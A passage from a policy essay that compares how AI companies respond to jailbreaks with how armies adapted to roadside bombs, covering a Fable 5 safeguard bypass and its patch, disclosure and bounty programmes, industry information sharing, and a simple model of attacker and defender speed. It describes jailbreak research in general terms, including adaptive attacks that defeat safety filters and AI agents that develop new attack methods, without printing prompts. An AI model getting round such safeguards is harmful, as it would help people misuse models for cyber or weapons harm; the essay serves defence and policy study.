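| Understanding | Anthropic had reviewed the report by the evening of 12 June | When it finished comparing other models |
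| Building | The new classifier was ready by 30 June | When work on it began and ended |
| Checking | CAISI tested the classifier before the government lifted the order | How long the tests took and what they covered |
| Negotiating | Talks ran from 12 to 30 June | Which disagreements took the most time |
| Spreading | Anthropic's own services had the patched model on 1 July | When each outside cloud service got it |

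Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington for talks over the first weekend, including its head of red-teaming for advanced models, Logan Graham, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part for the government. Citizen Digital's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* cites a person close to the talks, who said that after Monday's meeting the two sides weren't even discussing an end to the restrictions. By Tuesday 16 June they had reached an impasse. Two days later, Politico reported that they were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge the severity of future jailbreaks.

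On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards for keeping the model away from the wrong people. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so a better classifier for Fable can't explain his decision. At least part of the negotiation must have been about who could use the model and how far the government trusted Anthropic.

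The final agreement also covered more than the patch. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Nobody has said publicly whether the new classifier would have been enough to get the restrictions lifted without these promises.

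Engineers and negotiators were working at the same time, so the 19 days can't be divided neatly between them. The classifier may have been ready within a week and then waited for approval, or everyone may have been waiting for it to be finished. The record shows only that Anthropic could build such a patch, and the government could test it, in less than three weeks.

Anthropic might have patched the bypass more slowly if its newest model had still been earning money. It considered the bypass minor, so it might not have patched it at all.

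The public was exposed for a much shorter time. Anyone who knew the technique could use it on Fable from 9 June until the evening of 12 June, about three and a half days. Withdrawing the model blocked the technique about nine hours after the government's 1 p.m. call, faster than any retrained classifier could have. But legitimate users also lost access, and attackers could still find the same flaws with other companies' models.

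### After the patch

Anthropic said it would spend the following weeks getting the new classifier to block fewer harmless coding requests. Its next large correction, on 7 August, was to the separate biology filter. That was 59 days after launch, though the model had been available for only about 40 of those days.

Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology at first because harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The 85% cut in diverted biology requests mainly helped people asking everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors asking clinical ones. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for research, as Anthropic conceded.

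Less information is available about the cyber classifier. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch, before the June patch made them more common. By that account, the company took about three months to reverse the patch's increase in false positives, and did so in a new model. It is unclear whether false positives also fell for users of the original Fable 5.

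No well-documented bypass of the patched Fable 5 seems to have become public. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and it opened a programme for outsiders to report new ones. The lack of public bypasses is only mildly reassuring, since attackers may be keeping one secret. Hall had expected the count of 11 working jailbreaks to rise once testers regained access, because the shutdown had interrupted 0DIN's tests. The June classifier targeted Amazon's technique, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it also stopped any of those 11.

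## Do AI companies have the institutions that helped against bombs?

AI companies have counterparts to most of the arrangements that helped armies adapt to roadside bombs. Leading companies have staff who can respond quickly to a new jailbreak, and government institutes test some of their safeguards. The industry is weaker at collecting reports in one place and at hearing from outsiders. It also publishes almost nothing that would show whether the whole effort is working, which was the auditors' main complaint about JIEDDO too.

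### A shared record of jailbreaks

Specialists in Northern Ireland kept central records of bombs. AI companies could benefit from similar records of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's.

The closest equivalent is an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate the models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

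About a year later, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for cyber and biological misuse. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks members shared, how soon after discovery, or which vulnerabilities they fixed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement.

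The Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope because it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, the formal notice that a law may require after a serious event. It worries that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a weakness also meant they had to tell a regulator. Its members have an interest in fewer legal duties, but the worry is reasonable because companies can choose not to share.

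The Forum's narrow membership is a bigger limitation. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Chinese developers and the independent researchers who find many of the jailbreaks don't belong to it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

A second project, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 systems through which people can report AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while another organisation's had 53. Longer forms help the recipient but discourage people from reporting. Most systems did not ask for details that developers need, such as which version of a model the reporter used and through which product.

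Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The researchers built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to replace these separate reports. Someone reporting a flaw fills in at least six fields, and the system adds questions only where they apply. It then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, and the person chooses who should get it.

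One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, contact every developer and product maker that the flaw affects. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it.

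This would be a good counterpart to the central records in Northern Ireland, and it would reach companies outside the Forum. But it was still a demonstration when it opened in July 2026, and Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations were receiving reports directly. It also depends on companies choosing to act on the reports.

The US government has a newer collection point, but it handles software vulnerabilities rather than flaws in AI safeguards. On 2 June, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. They launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the patches. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle could help get that software patched, but the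 order doesn't assign it to repair the model's safeguards. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

Gold Eagle has some of JIEDDO's early problems. The national cyber director promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government was overselling Gold Eagle, though it could help organisations decide which patches to install first. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration also hadn't explained how Gold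 Eagle would fit with existing programmes at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

A later White House task force on AI seemed to leave CISA out altogether. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned this could hamper work with the operators of power grids and other essential services. JIEDDO also developed alongside older organisations and had no clear authority over them.

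### Hearing from outsiders

AI companies depend on outside researchers to tell them about jailbreaks, much as troops in Afghanistan depended on residents' tips about bombs. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it secret, and the choice depends partly on how the company treats people who report jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher has to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit findings to company staff, who grade them against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Researchers who are turned down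 or won't sign have no safe official way to report such a jailbreak.

If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models and reports it to one of them for a reward, these terms may also prevent the researcher from warning the other two. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 and earlier built Microsoft's first reward programme, asks why anyone would agree to such terms just to tell an organisation about its own problems.

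Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The biological risks aren't smaller than the cyber risks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber because of the pressure it came under when the government forced Fable 5 offline in June.

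Another possible cause of the difference is that a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, but nobody can recall dangerous biological instructions once they are public. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop researchers from saying, after a jailbreak is fixed, that it existed and how long the fix took.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. One unanswered email doesn't show how SpaceXAI handles reports in general, but companies should be especially careful not to miss reports this serious.

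Smaller companies are often no better. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors didn't mention AI in their policies. Another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Only 16%, mostly companies that provide models, specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. The study also found that 27% accepted jailbreak reports, though that figure probably covers only vendors with some policy on AI.

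Because Google thinks jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, it relies on reporting buttons inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as unlawful. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns on the legal form that it may take no action. Buttons like these can show a company with many users which answers people object to. But users have nowhere to describe the technique that produced an answer, which the company would need to know to fix the vulnerability.

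Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and is helping to draft Anthropic's severity scale, so it can learn about jailbreaks from other companies. But an independent researcher who breaks its models still has no proper way to report this to Google.

### When is it safe to publish?

If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed the flaw, anyone can copy it, but if the researcher never publishes, the company has less reason to hurry and the public never learns about the flaw. Software companies and security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, usually a few months, and then publishes.

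Jailbreaks make that compromise harder because one technique can affect several companies. Suppose one company fixes a shared jailbreak in two weeks, a second needs six, and a third never answers. Publishing after two weeks would expose the second and third companies' models. Waiting for all three would let the third company block publication indefinitely. A fixed deadline prevents that, but the third company's model may still be vulnerable when the deadline passes.

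Makers of open-weight models can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so no deadline is long enough to make the full technique safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies immediately. Companies would accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, and publish the criteria they use to judge severity. Ideally, independent experts would hear appeals.

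In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people submitting reports, grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company at the same time and set a deadline for the fix. Afterwards it would credit the researcher and pay a reward from a fund the companies contribute to.

Most of these ideas have worked for ordinary software, and they would fill the largest gap in the present system. The clearinghouse would create a new risk, because criminals and foreign states would want to steal its large collection of working jailbreaks. But secrecy can also fail, because a researcher whom a company ignores may sell the jailbreak or post it online in frustration, and the company then learns about it too late.

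### Pursuing the people behind attacks

Armies could raid the networks behind the bombs. AI companies can restrict or close a person's account, but they can't arrest anyone.

OpenAI may stop short of banning an account and instead watch it more closely, block a wider range of requests, or suggest that the user apply for one of its programmes for verified professionals. These steps are useful when the company can't tell whether a user is a criminal or a security researcher.

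OpenAI's description of this system gives no figures for banned accounts, banned users who came back, or changes in misuse. Even a count of bans would be hard to interpret, because a company that closes 1,000 accounts may have stopped 1,000 people or 100 people with ten accounts each. The American count of captured or killed insurgents had a similar weakness.

A determined person can also use someone else's account or switch to an open-weight model. Some of the people involved belong to organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Closing one member's account would hardly affect the people running the training.

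Prosecutors can take stronger action than companies. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would probably need the companies' records to bring such cases, much as raids on bomb networks relied on fingerprints from the laboratory.

The companies also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, though two have the same title. Judging by their titles, several are about influence operations, which may not require a jailbreak. Such reports can help other companies recognise the same group, but they cover only a selection of the cases a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed. Anthropic has promised to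 give the government its threat reports before publishing them.

Companies can also use identity checks to find people they can trust with more help. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security professionals help that it withholds from the public, such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply by proving their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, and the company vets both them and their planned work. OpenAI still monitors members of both programmes and prohibits the most dangerous requests.

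The army had no equivalent, because it couldn't register drivers and then jam only the unregistered ones. If honest specialists have separate access, the company can block more requests from everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work. But trusted users' accounts become a new target for theft. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. In its description of the programmes, it hasn't said how many people it has approved or whether any of them abused the access.

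### People who can respond at once

The nearest AI equivalents of the Navy's jammer specialists in Iraq are OpenAI's rapid response team and the round-the-clock team that Anthropic promised in June 2026.

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards by moving staff from other projects. This shows that a company can add people quickly when it considers a launch risky, but the other projects lose them. It is unclear how many stayed on safeguards after the launch.

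Experience matters as well as numbers. The private firms that attacked GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches, so they knew its rules and systems. Their experience is one of the closer parallels with the standing bomb-disposal unit in Northern Ireland, although these experts work for outside firms. They may also keep knowledge that OpenAI would otherwise lose when its own staff leave.

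The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company may be able to receive reports but not act on them. It advises companies to write response plans, practise them, and get to know the outside specialists they might need. Companies have published little about whether they do this. The public record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic have assigned people to respond, but not how well those people cope when several serious reports arrive at once.

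### Independent testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, give the safeguards on some leading models much more scrutiny than most early equipment against roadside bombs received in the field.

Besides earlier access to its models, Anthropic has promised the US government's testers computing power and help from its technical staff. It also plans to give the testers new safeguards built in response to a serious jailbreak so they can check whether they fix the problem.

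Both institutes depend on the companies' cooperation. The June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly doesn't authorise requiring a licence to release a model. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, so a company that declines testing can't be sure officials won't act against it.

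In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing compulsory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Compulsory tests would cover companies that don't volunteer, but they might also lead companies to share less with testers. The testers' findings have depended on seeing classifier labels and internal policies, which a company may be reluctant to show a regulator.

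Another weakness is that government evaluators of AI don't always publish their own findings. The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an incentive to repeat a favourable one. The UK institute publishes some of its results but doesn't always name the models. GAO, by contrast, published its own criticism of JIEDDO, along with the Pentagon's objections.

### Measuring results

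AI companies publish more than JIEDDO did about how their defences perform in tests, including refusal rates, false positives and the computing time spent searching for jailbreaks. But these figures, like JIEDDO's counts of adopted projects, don't measure real-world results. They leave out how often people get past the safeguards in daily use, how long weaknesses go unfixed, and how much harm follows.

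Readers would have to be careful with the public counts of jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. If a company opens a generous reward programme and reports rise from 10 a month to 50, that is because more people are looking for jailbreaks and more of them are telling the company, not because its model has become five times weaker.

Better reports would make the figures more useful. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that each report state how often a prompt produces the bad result. That would help readers distinguish a jailbreak that works 90 times in 100 from one that worked once and never again, since the two would look the same in a screenshot.

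Somebody also has to decide what counts as severe. The newsletter Resilient Cyber questions whether people will trust a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It suggests giving the scale to an independent standards group, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author helped found that system and so isn't neutral, but the concern about companies grading their own models doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

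Outside ratings of AI companies exist, but they don't measure how likely a company is to hear about a new jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. They got the same grade even though the first two accept some reports of jailbreaks and Google doesn't.

| What helped against bombs | AI counterpart | What it has produced | What is missing |
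|---|---|---|---|
| Central records of devices | Frontier Model Forum agreement; FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Jailbreak collections shared among six companies; a working demonstration | One record that every developer can use |
| Tips from local people | Reward programmes and reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic | Paid reports on weapons; an open channel for cyber | Channels at most other developers; freedom to publish after a fix |
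| Forensic work and raids on networks | Account restrictions, threat reports and identity checks at the companies; prosecutors | Published cases; safer access for verified specialists | Figures on bans and returning offenders |
| Fast purchasing, and experts beside the troops | Response teams at OpenAI and Anthropic | Repairs to reported jailbreaks | Published response times |
| Checks in the field | UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Jailbreaks found, and often fixed, before launch | A right to test; regular publication |
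| Training for the next units | Forum guidance and datasets; testers who return for each launch | Lessons passed from one model to the next | Access for companies outside the Forum |
| Authority to choose between rival projects | None across the industry | A draft severity scale | Anyone who can require a fix |

The last gap may matter less for AI companies than it did for the Pentagon. The Army and Navy spent years on rival jammers for the same troops, but each AI company protects its own model and can usually choose a fix without asking anyone. An outside authority would matter mainly when a company ignores a serious report.

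### Do liability and research incentives get in the way?

A company that records a jailbreak creates evidence that it knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such records could help people who later sue the company for negligence. If so, a company's lawyers may prefer that it never acknowledge a jailbreak report.

Some evidence suggests that companies worry about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. But this doesn't show that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons, since reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked. Liability can also give companies a reason to act on reports, because a company that ignored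 a clear warning could look worse in court than one that tried to fix the flaw.

Researchers also run legal risks. They usually have to break a company's terms of use to find a jailbreak, and the company's promise not to sue security researchers may not protect them if its programme for those researchers excludes jailbreaks. A company would give up little by clearly extending the promise to jailbreak research, and researchers would have one less reason to stay silent.

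Sharing between companies raises similar fears. The Forum says companies hold back when sharing might expose them to penalties or lawsuits. American law gives some protection to organisations that exchange information about cyber threats. But *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a July guide by the law firm K&L Gates, noted that the core protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Companies are unlikely to set up a lasting exchange when their legal protections may lapse within months.

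Academic incentives may discourage defence work in another way. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security. It counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

Zhang says attack papers are more common because they are easier to write and publish. An attack only has to break one model once, but reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. A later paper may also break the defence and embarrass the researchers who proposed it. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one at security conferences, but several leading AI conferences published slightly more defence papers. This suggests that the imbalance depends partly on what each research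 community rewards.

The figures are only loosely about jailbreaks, since they cover topics from face recognition to stolen training data. An overview of jailbreak filters was among the few overviews that cited more defences than attacks. A field may also need many attack papers early on, while researchers are still learning what can go wrong. Defences are worth little if nobody has tried hard to break them.

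Companies also do much of their defence work in private. They have good reasons not to tell attackers exactly how a classifier works, so counts of published papers probably understate the effort that goes into defence. But unless a larger company chooses to share its methods, smaller developers can't copy what already works and have to repeat the same mistakes.

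## Who adapts faster, and where does the comparison fail?

A company can probably fix a known weakness in the safeguards of a model it hosts much faster than an army could counter a new type of bomb. But attackers are also faster than bomb-makers were, because a jailbreak takes little effort to try and almost none to copy. No company publishes the figures that would show which side gains more, but a simple formula shows which figures matter.

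### A model of the race

Suppose that after each patch, attackers need A days on average to find a new hole, and the company then needs D days on average to notice and close it. Each cycle lasts A + D days, and a working hole exists for D of them. Over many cycles, the share of time with a hole open is:

D / (A + D)

The numbers here are illustrative. If A is 30 days and D is 3, a hole is open 9% of the time. If ten people search independently instead of one, the first success comes in a tenth of the time on average, so A falls to 3 days and the share rises to 50%. If the company then halves D to 1.5 days, the share falls to 33%, still far above 9%.

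The company could instead keep D at 3 days and make broader fixes that take attackers twice as long to get round. That also gives 33%, but with half as many holes:

| Case | A (days) | D (days) | Share of time a hole is open | New holes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 30 | 3 | 9% | 11 |
| Ten searchers | 3 | 3 | 50% | 61 |
| Ten searchers, repairs twice as fast | 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 81 |
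| Ten searchers, fixes twice as hard to get round | 6 | 3 | 33% | 41 |

Faster repairs lead to more holes per year because attackers start looking for the next one sooner. The increase matters a great deal if attackers need only one short opening, but hardly at all if they need a hole to stay open for weeks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reports a similar result from a more elaborate model, in which a defender divides its money between finding holes in advance and repairing them after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In that model, faster repair could make break-ins shorter without making them less likely.

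The formula assumes that only one hole exists at a time, that every fix is complete and that attackers search at random. Ten people who try the same ideas in the same order won't be ten times as fast as one, but ten who share what they learn could be more than ten times as fast. The formula also counts a hole as open as soon as anyone finds it, even if the finder keeps it secret.

Real fixes are often incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair flawed software and then checked whether other attacks still worked. After the original attack had stopped working, another succeeded in 92 of 524 checks, or 18%. If 18% of safeguard patches failed this way, the company would need about 1.2 rounds of repair per hole, and the 9% in the first case would rise to 11%, or to 17% if half the patches failed. The 18% is a poor guide to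 jailbreaks because the checks covered only five software environments, weren't independent and sometimes tested half-finished repairs.

Attackers can also choose between companies. If ten services each have a hole open 9% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them is open 61% of the time:

1 − (10/11)^10 ≈ 0.61

### What AI companies can do that armies couldn't

The dates from Iraq suggest how much the bombers gained from slow defenders. Armour-piercing bombs were in use for more than a year before the Rhino decoy arrived, and insurgents got round it in four to six weeks. With D at 365 days and A at 35, the formula gives 91%. This figure is rough, because Rhino never stopped every such bomb and some attacks had failed before it arrived.

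A company's D can be much shorter. A change on its servers reaches every user of a hosted model, whereas the Duke jammer took about 20 months to go from plan to first deployment. The company also has a record of failed attacks, because a blocked request leaves a log of what the attacker typed. Soldiers often didn't know when their jammer had stopped a bomb. The logs help less with successful attacks, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitoring looks like ordinary traffic.

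The company may get an early warning of a new jailbreak from people who mean little harm. Peng and colleagues point out that it matters whether people use a jailbreak for minor things, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone tries it on something dangerous. Bombers had less reason to reveal a new method to the army before using it to cause harm.

Companies can also make A longer by running automated attacks on their own model before release and fixing the weaknesses they find, so that outsiders have to look harder. An army could test its equipment against copies of captured bombs, but it couldn't run thousands of realistic ambushes a day.

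Banning accounts also slows the search. If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a jailbreak and loses each account after 50, they need 20 accounts. An army had to capture or kill a bomber to interrupt the attempts in the same way. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a paper on break-ins to computer systems, adds that defenders can slow attackers by, for example, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off an alarm.

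As a last resort, a company can switch a model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the government's order. An army could not have stopped using the roads without giving up much of its mission.

### Why ordinary software is slower to fix

Most other software runs on computers its makers don't control, so they have to write a patch and then wait for each computer's owner to install it.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, shows how large the backlog of unpatched flaws can get. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half without outside review. Maintainers had released patches for 629, or 12% of those reported. Anthropic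 also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The security firm VulnCheck reported a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than two months earlier, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. Neither source explains the gap between 217 and 629, but on either count, maintainers had fixed only a small minority of the findings.

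Not every report in the backlog is likely to lead to a disaster. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and the maintainers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner. But about 1,670 entries in the ledger were duplicates. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait, and some of those people could be criminals.

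Large companies also have many patches to install. IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026), a summary of an expert panel, reports that one monthly Microsoft release in the summer of 2026 covered 622 flaws, a record at the time. Jen Ellis, who helps oversee the main public catalogue of software flaws, told the panel that existing systems were "not designed to cope with this volume". Another panellist complained that most of the cost falls on the organisations that run the software rather than on its makers.

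Reporting flaws faster wouldn't necessarily get them fixed sooner. In its policy on *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings. It makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

Anthropic has made much more progress on its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Many may have been minor, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629 patches. But an organisation that controls both the software and the computers it runs on doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act.

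If a jailbroken model helps a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software, the AI company can block the jailbreak in days or weeks, but the hospital may still be vulnerable months later.

### What attackers can do that bomb-makers couldn't

A bomber whose attack failed could lose his materials, his freedom or his life, while an attacker whose prompt fails usually loses a few seconds and perhaps, eventually, an account. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make it affordable to run many attacks in parallel even if most fail. These attacks can run unattended, and if each attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 works, a success costs $1,000 on average.

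Successful jailbreaks also spread faster than new bomb designs did. A bomb-maker who learned to beat a jammer still had to get parts and teach others to build the new version. A jailbreak is often just text, so thousands of people can use it within hours of its being posted, and it may also work on other companies' models. Bomb designs moved between wars too, but the armour-piercing type took more than six years to get from Lebanon to Iraq.

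A patch may not last, either. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's safety training, and they note that new attacks became possible as models began to accept longer inputs. A company that releases a new model every few months therefore has to recheck old fixes and look for holes that couldn't have existed before. It doesn't always have to start over, though. When OpenAI retested older cyber jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, they no longer produced working exploits.

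Attackers can study a safeguard until they find its weak points. Le and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety filter, on an open-weight model. The filter cut the success rate of attacks prepared in advance from 25.6% to 8.2%. Against an attacking program that revised its prompts after each failure, the success rate fell only from 98% to 97.9%.

Developers can't patch downloaded copies of open-weight models, so D is effectively infinite for those copies. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data from 2025, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even strong safeguards on a hosted model can therefore keep a dangerous ability from determined criminals for only a limited time, unless open-weight developers find a way to leave that ability out of their own models.

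AI companies also have no equivalent of the improved relations between American troops and the local population, which Shell thinks made the greatest difference in Iraq. People who misuse AI are scattered around the world and have little in common, so no single political settlement would make most of them stop.

### When both sides search with AI

AI can shorten both A and D. If it makes both sides ten times as fast, the share of time that a hole is open doesn't change. Cutting A from 30 days to 3 and D from 3 days to 0.3 still leaves a hole open 9% of the time, although a new hole opens about 111 times a year and stays open for about seven hours.

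The company does worse if it can't speed up part of the repair. Suppose two of the original three days go to people who approve the patch and check that it doesn't block customers' legitimate work. AI makes everything else ten times as fast, so A falls to 3 days but D falls only to 2.1. A hole is then open 41% of the time. Skipping the human checks would save time but risk releasing patches that block too much or don't work.

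Attackers could plausibly already use AI to develop new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help developed attack methods that beat more than 30 existing ones, and some also worked on models the agents hadn't practised on. A company can run similar searches on its own model before release, with better access to the model's inner workings than outsiders have.

Heldt and colleagues compared how well AI agents attack and repair the same software. They used flaws with no published solutions, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents scored higher at repair in two of the five environments and at attack in the other three. On 209 publicly known flaws, an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and one using Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An agent using the older GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 175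 repairs and 161 attacks, but that difference could be due to chance.

These scores don't show who would win a real contest. In the unpublished tasks, a repair also had to keep the software working, which is a harder standard than making an attack succeed once. The experiments covered software flaws, and an agent that repairs code well may be no good at improving a safety classifier.

More searching for flaws could eventually favour defenders if they run out of flaws to fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses an argument of this kind by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker can use any they miss, but a system that never changes has only a finite number. The paper adds that this helps only organisations that invest in defence.

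Majumdar and Chavan work out how long the search might take. They assume that the company repairs every hole it finds and that old repairs keep working. If there are N possible attacks, and each unfixed one has at least a probability ε of being found in each round of testing, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most:

N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, the company can be at least 99% sure of having fixed them all after 225 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only 13 rounds, but halving the chance of finding each one roughly doubles the wait, to 455 rounds. How hard the attacks are to find therefore matters more than how many there are, and AI search would help most by finding attacks that people wouldn't think to try.

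The result changes if the system keeps growing. When a company adds new tools or allows longer conversations, it also makes new attacks possible. It may eventually block each one without ever having all of them blocked at once. Today's AI products are more like this growing system than a fixed one, so companies should expect the race to continue even if their testing becomes excellent.

### Safeguards as a way to buy time

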